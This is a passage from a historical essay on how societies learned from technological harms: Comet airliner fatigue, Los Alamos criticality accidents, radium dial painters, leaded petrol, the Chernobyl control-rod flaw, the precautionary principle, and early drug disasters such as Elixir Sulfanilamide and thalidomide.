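The earlier strength tests had changed that section. At twice the normal pressure, the metal at the window corners stretched permanently. When the pressure was released, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched part. Normal pressure afterwards put less strain on those corners than on the corners of a new cabin, so the test section was more durable than the aircraft that carried passengers. The inquiry's experts thought this explained at least part of the misleading result.

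After the Naples crash the government withdrew the Comet's certificate and asked Sir Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, to investigate. He decided to test a whole cabin, so his staff built a tank around a third Comet, Yoke Uncle, and filled both with water. Water hardly compresses, so the cabin would split without much violence, whereas a cabin full of air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. Pumps raised and lowered the pressure while jacks bent the wings, and Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reported that the team could reproduce a three-hour flight in five minutes. Yoke Uncle had already made 1,230 real flights, and after the equivalent of 1,830 more, the cabin burst from the corner of a window. Algae in the water had stained part of the crack, so it must have been open for several cycles before the cabin gave way.

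The team then fixed strain gauges near the window corners and estimated a stress of 43,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of the skin. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that was an average over two or three inches of metal, and a crack starts where the stress is highest.

The tank test proved that a Comet could fail in this way, and the wreckage showed that Yoke Peter had. The Royal Navy searched the seabed with underwater television, and salvage crews recovered about 70% of the aircraft by weight. Scrapes of paint on the wings had come from pieces of the cabin, so the cabin must have burst while the wings were still attached. Then an Italian fishing boat brought up part of the cabin roof, with two small windows that covered a radio aerial. The break had started there, not at a passenger window as popular accounts often say, and experts found signs of fatigue beside a bolt hole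 at a corner of the rear one of these two windows.

One witness, W. Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, still doubted that two aircraft would fail so early if Yoke Uncle's life of 3,060 flights was typical. Yoke Peter had made 1,290 pressurised flights and Yoke Yoke only 900. P. B. Walker of Farnborough replied that when stress is high, the lives of supposedly identical structures vary by at least nine to one, while those of the three aircraft differed by only 3.4 to one. Lord Cohen, who led the inquiry, accepted that fatigue caused Yoke Peter's crash at Elba, partly because investigators had ruled out every other cause anyone could suggest. Too little of Yoke Yoke was recovered to prove that fatigue also caused the Naples crash.

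The Comet's crashes were sudden, but the damage that caused them built up unseen on every flight, much as radiation damage built up in the hands of X-ray workers. Other Comets in service were ageing in the same way. The modifications made after the Elba crash failed because the people choosing them were guessing at the cause before they had most of the wreckage.

Cohen did not blame de Havilland, which he thought had followed good practice for its time. The law required him to recommend ways of avoiding similar accidents, and he advised measuring stress in detail and testing complete cabins, probably one under steady load and another under repeated load. The Science Museum Group's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks* notes that the investigation and remedy took four years, by which time Boeing and Douglas had come to dominate the market. Those companies could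 also learn from the published findings, while bearing almost none of the harm that de Havilland and its passengers had suffered.

### How much safer flying became

The Comet crashes also led David Warren, an Australian chemist who helped investigate them, to propose a device that would record what pilots said before an accident. Recorders of cockpit sound, speed, height and control movements later became standard equipment, so investigators relied less on wreckage and witnesses.

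Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jan Reig Torra measured the long-term change in a 2024 paper, *Airline safety*. They calculated the worldwide risk that a passenger would die each time he or she boarded a commercial flight:

| Period | Passenger deaths |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 per 350,000 boardings |
| 1998–2007 | 1 per 2.7 million boardings |
| 2018–2022 | 1 per 13.7 million boardings |

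The risk fell by a factor of about 39 in half a century. Investigation does not explain all of the decline, because jet engines, navigation and air traffic control improved over the same years, and airlines also learned from reports of near misses. The improvement was also uneven, and in the latest period the risk in the most dangerous group of countries was more than thirty times that in the safest group. The series ends before the large crashes in South Korea in December 2024 and India in June 2025, so the next figure may be worse.

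### What criticality is

When a plutonium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split (fission) and release energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these neutrons escape from the metal, and others split more nuclei. If each fission causes on average exactly one more, the reaction sustains itself and the material is *critical*. The reaction dies out if the average is below one and grows if it is above one.

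Whether a piece of plutonium is critical depends on its shape and surroundings as well as its mass. A sphere loses fewer neutrons than a thin sheet. Surrounding the sphere with a reflector, a material that bounces neutrons back, has a similar effect to adding plutonium. Even a human hand reflects some neutrons.

A small share of the neutrons emerge seconds after the fission, and these make it possible to control a reactor. If the reaction needs them to keep going, its power rises slowly enough for people or machines to respond. Past a slightly higher threshold, called *prompt critical*, the neutrons released immediately are enough to sustain the reaction, and the power can shoot up in a fraction of a second. In bare metal, the surge usually stops when heat expands the metal and lets more neutrons escape. Anyone standing beside the metal may already have received a fatal dose of radiation,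 even though there is no nuclear explosion.

### Two deaths from one plutonium core

At Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, physicists built assemblies of fissile material by hand to measure how close each was to going critical. They knew this was dangerous. In June 1945, water leaked into a box of uranium cubes during one experiment. The uranium went critical, and three people received significant doses of radiation. The apparatus had no device for shutting the reaction down quickly.

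On the night of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was working with only a guard in the room. He was stacking tungsten carbide bricks, each weighing 4.4 kilograms, around a 6.2-kilogram ball of plutonium. As he held the last brick over the stack, his neutron counters warned him that adding it would make the assembly supercritical. He pulled his hand back, and the brick slipped and fell onto the middle. He knocked it away and took the stack apart, but he had received about 510 rem, a dose that often kills, and he died within a month. (The rem is an older unit of radiation dose.)

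The laboratory responded by requiring at least two people and two neutron monitors at such experiments. Staff also began to plan equipment they could operate from a distance, but in the meantime they went on assembling cores by hand.

Louis Slotin, a Canadian physicist, was one of the laboratory's leading experts on this work and advised on similar experiments at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. He had reportedly spent many hours at Daghlian's hospital bedside. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, is said to have told Slotin that he would be dead within a year if he kept doing the experiment his way.

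On 21 May 1946 Slotin was demonstrating the experiment to colleagues, using the same plutonium ball. The ball sat in a beryllium half-shell, and he was lowering a second half-shell over it with his left thumb through a hole in the top. Experimenters normally put spacers between the shells to keep them from closing, but Slotin used a screwdriver, and it slipped. The Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* includes an account in which a guard named Cleary saw a blue light and felt intense heat. Slotin threw the shells apart at once, and the men hurried to the infirmary. Canada's History's *Dr. Louis Slotin and "The Invisible Killer"* describes a sour taste in his mouth, a burning feeling in his left hand, and vomiting as soon as he left the building. He had received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. The seven other people in the room received between about 37 and 360 rem.

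The rules written after Daghlian's death addressed the danger of working alone. A second person and a second monitor could not stop a shell from falling, and no one could react before the dose was delivered. This was single-loop learning, because the laboratory still assumed that people should hold reflectors by hand.

Histories of the laboratory attribute the hand assembly to wartime urgency. That may explain how the practice began, but it continued after Japan announced its surrender. Daghlian's accident happened six days after the announcement, and Slotin died nine months after that.

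Slotin's death led Los Alamos to run its critical experiments from a control room a quarter of a mile away, starting in April 1947. Accidents continued, but the operators survived them. In the foreword to *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), Hugh Paxton, who worked at Los Alamos for decades, recalls that the person at the controls during the first of these accidents exclaimed "a disaster!", though distance made it harmless. In February 1957 a uranium assembly called Lady Godiva produced about 40 times as many fissions as Slotin's accident. The burst wrecked the uranium parts, but none of the operators received a significant dose.

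### Later criticality accidents

McLaughlin and colleagues describe 60 accidents up to 1999. Thirty-eight happened in critical experiments or research reactors, where people bring material close to critical on purpose, and these killed 12 people. The other 22 happened in plants that processed plutonium or uranium, where nobody intended a chain reaction, and these killed nine.

The plants had to learn much of this again. Distance and shielding protected Los Alamos experimenters, but workers in most plants stood within reach of the tanks and depended on limits to how much material each tank held. In December 1958 an operator at the Los Alamos plutonium plant switched on the stirrer in a tank where plutonium had collected in the upper layer of liquid. The stirring changed the layer's shape enough to make it critical, and the operator died about a day and a half later.

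Secrecy also made it harder to learn from nuclear accidents. Three accidents had already happened at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant, before the first one at an American plant in June 1958, but the Soviet government kept them secret, so American engineers could not learn from them. Detailed accounts of many of the Soviet accidents became generally available only after Russian and American specialists began working together in the 1990s. By contrast, the Comet findings came out within a year of the Naples crash.

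McLaughlin and colleagues found no reported plant accidents in the first decade of large-scale work, then about one a year in each country around 1960, and about one every ten years after the mid-1960s. They attribute the decline to specialist staff, written standards, more attention from managers and better-shaped vessels. A tall, narrow vessel lets so many neutrons escape that the liquid inside is much less likely to go critical, whatever the operator does. By 1968 Russian plants had replaced more than 95% of their unsuitable vessels. The accident counts are not adjusted for how much material the plants handled, so they are weaker evidence of improvement than the airline series.

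The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) dates the last such accident in the United States to 1978 and the last reported anywhere to 1999. Plant owners have had a strong reason to prevent another. The society notes that since the mid-1970s, accidents have tended to close plants for a very long time, and some never reopened.

### Why a death did not always teach

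When harm is immediate, some of the obstacles that delayed protection from X-rays disappear. Nobody at Los Alamos spent four years arguing about what had injured Daghlian, and he could not have hidden his injuries to protect the field. A crash or a criticality accident also prompts an inquiry while the evidence is fresh. But an obvious cause can end the inquiry too early. A slipped brick explains why Daghlian died, and a pilot's mistake seems to explain why a Comet ran off a runway. In both cases, people changed the equipment only after a second, fatal accident.

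Experience can also mislead the people closest to the danger. Suppose a procedure goes fatally wrong once in every hundred attempts. Someone who has done it a dozen times has an 89% chance of having had no accident, and may take that clean record as proof of skill. Slotin had done the experiment many times, and he decided for himself how to do it. A Comet captain in April 1954, by contrast, could not have chosen to keep carrying passengers, because the government had withdrawn the aircraft's certificate.

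At Mayak in December 1968, plutonium solution went critical as an operator poured it into an unsuitable vessel. Everyone evacuated. The shift supervisor then tricked a radiation officer into leaving him alone, went back into the room and apparently tried to move or empty the vessel. The solution went critical again and killed him. He knew what had just happened, but McLaughlin and colleagues stress that nobody should re-enter until specialists understand the accident and have approved a plan.

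In June 1997 an experimenter at Sarov, a Russian weapons laboratory, was building a uranium assembly by hand. He was working alone, which was against the rules. The laboratory had a machine that could bring the two halves of an assembly together by remote control, but people still stacked each half by hand. He was copying a successful experiment from 1972 and wrote down the outer diameter of its copper reflector as 265 millimetres instead of 205. As a result, there was already too much copper under the uranium when the next shell slipped onto it, and he saw a flash. He died within three days, 51 years after Slotin's death.

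## Were the dangers really unknown at the time?

The common excuse for early harms, that nobody could have known better, is only partly true of the cases so far. Reports of burns appeared within months of the discovery of X-rays, and Louis Slotin kept doing by hand the kind of experiment that had already killed a colleague. Asking whether "people" knew about a danger can also be misleading, because one person may have had good evidence of it while the person at risk had none.

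### Marie Curie and radium

Marie Curie discovered radium with her husband Pierre in 1898. Rentetzi (2017), in *Marie Curie and the perils in radium*, argues that she was one of the first to set up protection against it, contrary to the popular story that she ruined her health because she did not know, or did not care, what radium was doing to her. In 1925 Curie worked with the French National Academy of Medicine to press for lead screens and regular blood tests in the radium industry. She recommended blood tests, exercise and fresh air to the researchers in her own laboratory. In 1929 she wrote in a speech for a meeting of American cancer doctors that radium "is dangerous in untrained hands".

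Marie Curie was trained, but she still handled radioactive material without gloves while preparing reference samples of radium, and the burns badly damaged her fingers. By 1929 she had also had four cataract operations. She died in 1934, aged 66, of aplastic anaemia, which had also killed the radiologist Ironside Bruce.

The speech suggests how she could know about the danger and still underrate it. She thought the main problem was unqualified users, and wanted only certified people in research institutes like hers to work with radium. Training makes accidents less likely, but radiation harms an expert's bone marrow as readily as a beginner's. Of the measures she recommended, only the lead screen blocked the rays. A blood test finds damage only after it has begun.

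### The women who painted watch dials

During the First World War, American companies began hiring young women to paint watch dials with luminous paint that contained radium. Wikipedia's *Radium Girls* gives a figure of about 4,000 workers in the United States and Canada. To paint the tiny numerals, the women shaped their brushes to a point with their lips, swallowing a little paint each time. The body treats radium much like calcium, so some of it settles in the bones and irradiates them from inside for years. French dial painters used small sticks tipped with cotton and had no reason to lick them, as Curie told American reporters.

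The U.S. Radium Corporation in Orange, New Jersey, had sent doctors literature describing radium's "injurious effects". Its chemists worked with lead screens, tongs and masks, but the painters had no such protection. HistoryNet reports that women later remembered their bosses saying, "Not to worry if you swallow any radium, it'll make your cheeks rosy."

The chemists' equipment protected them mainly from the radiation of larger amounts of radium outside the body, whereas the paint contained only traces, so the equipment doesn't prove that the company knew it was poisoning the painters. Some doctors were then giving patients radium by mouth or injection for many complaints, and a manager in 1917 could have honestly believed that swallowing a trace was harmless. The chemists' precautions were also inadequate, and the company's chief chemist, Edwin Leman, died in 1925.

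By then ignorance was no longer a good excuse. Painters had begun to fall ill with anaemia and decaying jaws, and the company's president, Arthur Roeder, asked Cecil Drinker, a Harvard expert on industrial health, to investigate. According to the Harvard School of Public Health (2013), Drinker, his wife Katherine and another colleague found a factory full of radioactive dust where nobody had taken steps to protect the workers. In their 1924 report, they blamed radium. Roeder objected to its publication, and the company gave state officials a false version that made the workers seem healthy. The Drinkers published their findings in 1925, after they learned of the false version.

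Harrison Martland, the county's medical examiner, established that radium was the cause. This was difficult because anaemia and diseased jaws can have other causes, and doctors had put one painter's death in 1922 down to syphilis. Martland therefore measured radioactivity in the bodies of the dead and tested the breath of living painters for radon, the gas that radium produces as it decays. Garrison, Morton and Norman, in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, list his 1925 paper as evidence from autopsies that swallowing radium could kill. Its title refers to "unrecognized dangers", and most doctors had indeed not recognized the dangers of swallowing radium. By 1931 he had attributed eighteen deaths to radium, and five of those women had bone cancer.

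Five painters, led by Grace Fryer, sued U.S. Radium in 1927. The company argued that they had sued too late, because New Jersey gave injured workers two years to sue and their illnesses had taken longer than that to appear. The two sides settled in 1928. Each woman received $10,000, a pension of $600 a year and her medical costs, and the company admitted no fault. Rentetzi writes that in 1929 the deaths of radium workers led American radiological societies to form a joint committee on protection. By then, the painters' bones had been absorbing radiation for a decade, and the radium was still in them.

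### Tetraethyl lead in the factory

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from "knocking", the rattle of fuel burning too abruptly. This let car makers build more powerful engines. Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and several scientists warned Midgley and his superior, Charles Kettering, about tetraethyl lead specifically. One of them, the chemist Charles Kraus, called it "a creeping and malicious poison" (quoted in Kovarik, *Ethyl*, 2005).

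William Mansfield Clark, a chemist, warned the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. An official proposed experiments, but the director of the division that would have done them refused. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, he objected that the work might take a year, and that ordinary use of the fuel "should show whether there is a risk to man". His approach would have revealed any danger only after members of the public had been harmed. When the Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked the chemical company DuPont about the danger, Midgley replied that the question had received serious thought but that nobody had collected experimental data.

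Midgley had lead poisoning that winter. Chemistry LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead* quotes a letter in which he wrote that his lungs were affected and he had to drop all work and get fresh air. Three of his laboratory staff were also ill. In December 1922 he told a Cornell chemist that people working with the compound might get painter's colic, a form of lead poisoning, but that this was "nothing to worry about as several of our boys have it". X-ray operators had dismissed their red hands in much the same way. Midgley went to Miami to recover and wrote from there that poisoning the public was "almost impossible"; his recovery may even have reassured him.

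The men who made the additive in bulk received much larger doses. Two died at General Motors' plant in Dayton, Ohio, in April 1924. Others died at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, which workers called the "House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men snatched at hallucinated insects. In September Standard Oil opened a third unit, at Bayway, New Jersey. Workers there unbolted the reaction vessel between stages, which released concentrated fumes, and pushed the steaming lead residue through a grate with shovels and boots. DuPont engineers who visited that month were "greatly shocked at the manifest danger", but Standard ignored them. In late October five Bayway workers died within days of each other. Rosner and Markowitz calculate that more than 80% of the 49 people in the unit died or suffered severe poisoning.

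The story of the shocked engineers comes from DuPont's internal history, and DuPont had an obvious interest in blaming its partner. DuPont's own engineers took the danger seriously but still underestimated it. They designed an enclosed system to keep workers away from the fumes, but after it opened in January 1925, four more men died in the new unit that winter.

Estimates of the total vary. In May 1925 Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour organisation, counted 11 deaths and 149 poisonings, while Kovarik's figures add up to at least 19 deaths. Some victims disappeared from view. Joseph Leslie, a Bayway worker, spent 40 years in a psychiatric hospital while most of his family believed he was dead.

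On 30 October 1924, Midgley poured tetraethyl lead over his hands in front of reporters and blamed the injuries on workers who had ignored instructions. The county prosecutor, however, said that many of the workers had not known they were in danger.

### The 1925 conference and the decades after it

New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol after the Bayway deaths, and the Surgeon General called a conference for 20 May 1925. The companies accepted that the pure compound was dangerous to make, but said drivers and pedestrians were safe because petrol diluted it more than a thousandfold. Midgley told The World, a New York newspaper, that their sales of perhaps 300 million gallons in two years had been "a large-scale service test" in which no garage or filling-station worker had fallen ill.

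Such a test could detect sudden poisoning, but two years was too short to find harm that takes longer to appear. In an April speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on lead, thought that a factory might control its own conditions, but asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?"

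Most of the public health experts at the conference disagreed with those who wanted a ban. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that nothing in the statistics of large cities would justify one. The Surgeon General could not have imposed a ban anyway. He explained in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) that no federal law let his service control interstate shipments of the additive, even if it proved harmful.

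The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which the companies had set up to sell the additive, suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed seven experts to study the risk to the public. Investigators examined 252 men in Ohio, comparing drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol with others who did not, and with men from two factories where lead dust was a serious problem. In *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities* (January 1926), Howell, Chesney and colleagues found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that the small amounts of lead they had seen accumulating in people might eventually cause chronic disease, and that conditions could change if use became widespread. They urged Congress to pay for further research.

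That was a reasonable summary of a seven-month study. Sales resumed, but the government did not carry out the follow-up research. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, did it with the industry's money, and the industry funded most research on the subject for about forty years. Kehoe held that lead occurred naturally in the body and did no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults.

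The geochemist Clair Patterson exposed a basic error in this reasoning in 1965. While trying to measure the age of the Earth, he kept finding lead contamination in his samples, and he concluded that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Earlier researchers had assumed that the lead levels in modern people were natural, when they were largely due to pollution, and Kehoe had no unexposed people for comparison.

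In December 1973, 48 years after Henderson's speech, the United States issued its first health-based limit on lead in petrol, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009). Every country has now stopped using leaded petrol in cars. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* concludes that leaded petrol reduced the intelligence of millions of children and contributed to early deaths from heart and kidney disease in adults.

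The long-term effects of leaded gasoline were uncertain in 1925, but the companies hid what they knew about alternatives. Midgley told the American Chemical Society that April that lead was the only material known to reduce engine knocking. Kovarik found that Midgley himself had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene reduced knocking, and that Standard Oil was already selling a benzene blend. Both alternatives had drawbacks, since benzene is toxic and alcohol had to make up 10 to 20% of the fuel, whereas a penny's worth of lead treated a gallon. But officials could not weigh these alternatives because the companies denied that they existed.

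The companies also controlled some of the evidence. General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, and a revised contract gave Ethyl the right to approve the results before publication. Emery Hayhurst, a respected Ohio health official, advised the Workers' Health Bureau while secretly consulting for Ethyl. He also wrote an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* that vouched for the fuel's safety.

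### The flaw in the Chernobyl reactor

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded during a test at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. Operators had tried to shut it down moments earlier, and the attempt may have made things worse.

To stop a reactor, operators insert control rods, which absorb neutrons. In the RBMK, the Soviet design used at Chernobyl, a length of graphite hung below most of the rods. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core could speed up for a few seconds. Inserting the rods completely took 18 seconds.

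Engineers had measured this effect more than two years before the explosion. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by expert advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, states that they found it in late 1983 while starting up two reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the one at Chernobyl that later exploded. The project's scientific manager called it extremely dangerous. The chief designer told the other power stations about it and said he would change the design, but never did. He also recommended limiting the number of rods that operators could raise fully, but the stations never adopted the limit, which was too loose to remove the danger anyway.

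Many engineers believed the effect would never matter in practice, and the first measurements may have encouraged that belief. A letter translated by the website Forgotten Chernobyl reports that lowering 24 emergency rods together gave an initial boost equal to only 3% of the gap between critical and prompt critical. But the size of the effect depended on the state of the core, including how many rods were already in it. Calculations after the accident showed that an emergency shutdown slowed the reaction strongly when the equivalent of 30 rods were inserted, but with seven it accelerated the reaction for the first eight seconds.

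The rules required at least 15 control rods in the core. Operators thought this minimum was there to help them spread power evenly through the core, and they had no convenient display of how many rods were inserted. On the night of the test, they had raised almost all of them.

In August 1986, Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the operators were to blame for nearly all of the Chernobyl accident, and left out the flaw in the control rods. The IAEA's advisers found this account plausible and repeated much of it. Some analysts then had trouble reproducing the power surge without another mechanism, and Western researchers suggested the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. In the 1992 report, the advisers withdrew several accusations against the operators. Running the reactor below 700 megawatts, for example, had not broken any rule. The advisers still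 severely criticised the operators for changing the test as they went along.

The IAEA group could not prove that the rods were what finally destroyed the reactor, since other weaknesses in the design might have done so too. It still called it "reprehensible" that people had known about the flaw for so long without removing it. After the accident, Soviet engineers altered the rods and built an emergency system that worked in 2.5 seconds. Engineers had noticed the danger and found its cause before the explosion and, according to a Soviet commission, had proposed these kinds of remedy, but nobody made the power stations adopt them.

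### Were most warnings right?

The largest collection of such cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two volumes. The first, published in 2001, covered subjects including asbestos, collapsing fisheries and "mad cow" disease. The second added 20 cases, among them leaded petrol, mercury and DDT. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency asked contributors to the first volume to judge decisions in the "spirit of the times", without hindsight.

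That instruction makes the individual histories fairer, but it does not correct for how the European Environment Agency chose them. The agency acknowledges that most are "false negatives", in which somebody gave an early warning and nobody took preventive action. The cases show that warnings preceded many disasters, but not how often warnings turn out to be right. If scientists gave a hundred warnings, a book about ten that proved justified would look much the same whether the other ninety were right or wrong.

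The first volume included no false alarms because its editors could not find an example they considered strong enough. In the second volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013) reviewed 88 cases that critics had described as needless scares. Dialogue Earth reports that only four were false alarms. About a third showed evidence of a genuine risk, and for another third it was too early to tell.

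An article published by the Cambridge Network, a British business and research association, objected to the chapter's definition of a false alarm. A case counted only if a government had acted on the warning and scientists now had high confidence that the risk was low, so baseless scares that governments ignored were excluded. This is a good objection to the figure of four, but it does not affect the cases where the supposed scare was a real danger. The review is useful evidence that people who complained of overreaction were often wrong. It is weak evidence of what share of all warnings are mistaken, because nobody has a list of all warnings.

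### The problem of hindsight

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once you know that it happened. In the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He also told some of them how the war ended, but he gave different people different endings. They rated the ending they were given as more likely than people who had not been told it did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Most of them had been given a false ending, so they were finding reasons for something that had not happened.

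Readers of a history of leaded petrol similarly know that Henderson was right, so Vaughan looks foolish or corrupt. But even Rosner and Markowitz, who are critical of the industry, say that the evidence in 1925 was ambiguous. A doctor who treated survivors from Bayway could not explain why some men were excreting lead but had no symptoms. Frederick Flinn, who studied the additive for Ethyl, admitted in a private letter that more work had left him more confused about whether the public was in danger, though he was convinced there was some hazard.

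The best protection against hindsight bias is to rely on what people wrote and did before they knew the outcome. The chemists' lead screens, Midgley's letters from his sickbed and the 1983 measurements at Ignalina are all evidence of this kind. The selection of evidence can still mislead, because investigators searched the Soviet files after the explosion, knowing what to look for. Those files presumably also held memos warning of faults that never hurt anyone.

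How much evidence is needed to justify a precaution also depends on its cost. Giving the dial painters a different tool, or restricting how far operators could raise the rods, would have been cheap enough to justify on a modest suspicion. Banning leaded petrol would have been expensive, so it was reasonable to ask for more evidence, but not to rely on the seller to find it.

### Unknown, suspected, known or concealed

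The cases can be sorted by how much evidence people had at the time, and what they did with it.

| Category | State of the evidence | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Nobody had a good reason to expect the harm | Cancer from X-rays, in 1896 |
| Suspected | There was cause for concern, but informed people could disagree | Leaded exhaust fumes, in 1925; traces of swallowed radium, before the painters fell ill |
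| Known | People who could have prevented the harm had good evidence of the danger | Handling radium with bare hands; making tetraethyl lead at Bayway; Slotin's experiment; the Chernobyl rods after 1983 |
| Concealed | Someone withheld or falsified evidence that others needed | The altered report on the radium factory; the alternatives to lead; the Soviet account in Vienna |

The same danger can belong in different rows for different people. In 1924 Roeder had an expert report on his factory, while a woman starting work there had only her supervisor's assurance. Curie and Slotin, unlike her, had some means of judging the risks they took. The Chernobyl operators did not know that their shutdown system could speed up the reaction. This seems to have been due more to neglect than to a plan to deceive them, since the designer had sent word to the power stations and nobody followed it up. The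 silence in Vienna came too late to cause the explosion, but it kept engineers elsewhere from learning what had probably gone wrong.

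## What decides how many people are hurt before a lesson is learned?

In the autumn of 1937, Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine, killed about 105 Americans before officials recovered nearly all the remaining bottles. Around 1960, the sedative thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children in the womb before its makers withdrew it. The manufacturers had not discovered either danger before they started selling the drugs. The number of victims depended largely on how soon somebody else discovered the danger and how many people were taking the drug by then.

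The number of people a technology injures is roughly the number exposed before protection arrives, multiplied by the risk to each of them. Even a small risk can therefore hurt many people if the technology spreads quickly or the harm is slow to appear.

### Latency and the speed of adoption

Suppose the number of people who have used a product doubles every *d* years, and that harm appears *L* years after a person first uses it. When the first users fall ill, the number exposed has grown by a factor of

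2^(*L*/*d*).

If use doubles every year and the harm takes five years to appear, the number of people who have used the product grows 32-fold (2⁵) before the first users fall ill. If 1,000 people used it at the start and it harms 1% of users, ten people fall ill after five years, but by then 32,000 have used it. If one use is enough to cause the harm, another 310 will fall ill later even if sales stop that day.

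| Latency | Use doubles every year | Every 2 years | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |
| 10 years | 1,024 | 32 | 4 |

Doctors rarely recognise the first cases at once, and the time they spend looking for the cause has the same effect as extra latency. If they need two more years in this example, the factor rises from 32 to 128, and the product eventually hurts 1,280 people instead of 320. If use had doubled only every two years, the same seven-year delay would have led to about 113 injuries. Slower adoption therefore reduces injuries even if nobody learns faster. Software can spread faster than any drug, as chatbots have.

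The formula applies only while use is growing at a steady rate. Use can't keep doubling once most people are exposed, as nearly everyone eventually was to leaded petrol. Long latency is also less dangerous if the same technology causes a milder injury sooner. X-ray burns appeared within weeks, and the risk to new workers fell long before most of the cancers developed.

### What a clean record proves

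Companies often defend a product by pointing out that it has not hurt anyone yet. If each use carries a risk *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After *n* trials without harm, they can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 3/*n*, but they cannot say that it is zero.

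A drug that 300 volunteers take safely could still injure up to one user in 100. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 volunteers with no injuries, and even that risk would mean 100 injuries among a million users. The rule of three slightly overstates the limit when there are few trials, but even by the exact calculation, someone who has done a dangerous experiment twelve times without an accident cannot rule out a risk of about 22% each time.

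Only trials that could have revealed the harm count towards *n*. Thomas Midgley's two-year "service test" of leaded petrol added nothing to *n* for diseases that take longer than two years to appear. The trials must also resemble later use, so a thousand flights in good weather are little evidence that a plane is safe in icy conditions.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937

Sulfanilamide was an effective new treatment for streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody tested whether it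 was poisonous. The law did not require such a test, but medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

The first of 633 shipments of the drug went out in early September. Many of the victims were children with sore throats. Their kidneys failed, and they were ill and in severe pain for one to three weeks. On 11 October, only about five weeks after the first shipments, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association that an unfamiliar sulfanilamide mixture had killed several people. The association's laboratory identified the solvent as the poison, and the association issued warnings through newspapers and radio.

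The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to finding the rest. They read thousands of sales slips. Some prescriptions identified the patient only by a note such as "Betty Jane, 9 months old". One salesman in Texas told them where his stock had gone only after state authorities jailed him. Some doctors also hid what had happened, perhaps because they feared blame. A doctor in South Carolina told an inspector that he had given the medicine to five people and that none had died, but four had. The inspector found a labelled bottle on the grave of one of the four, where the family had placed it according to custom.

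The company had made 240 gallons, and the searchers recovered all but about six. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage*, a medical history of the episode, puts the death toll at 105, and The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* breaks that down into 71 adults and 34 children. An FDA chronology gives 107. By the lower count, the elixir killed about 18 people for each gallon patients drank. At that rate, the full 240 gallons would have killed about 4,300. The search therefore probably saved many more people than the elixir killed. It could succeed because the deaths came soon enough that most of the stock was still in bottles.

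### Thalidomide, 1957 to 1961

The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957 and advertised it as completely safe. The drug also relieved morning sickness. By 1959, an estimated one million people in Germany were taking it every day, according to Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz*. Companies sold it in 46 countries under names including Contergan in Germany and Distaval in Britain.

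The first known victim of thalidomide was the daughter of a Grünenthal employee who had brought samples home to his pregnant wife, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*. She was born without ears on Christmas Day 1956, almost ten months before the drug's launch. The harm was visible at birth, only about eight months after exposure in early pregnancy. But nobody established the cause until November 1961, so nearly all the delay came from failing to recognise that the drug was responsible.

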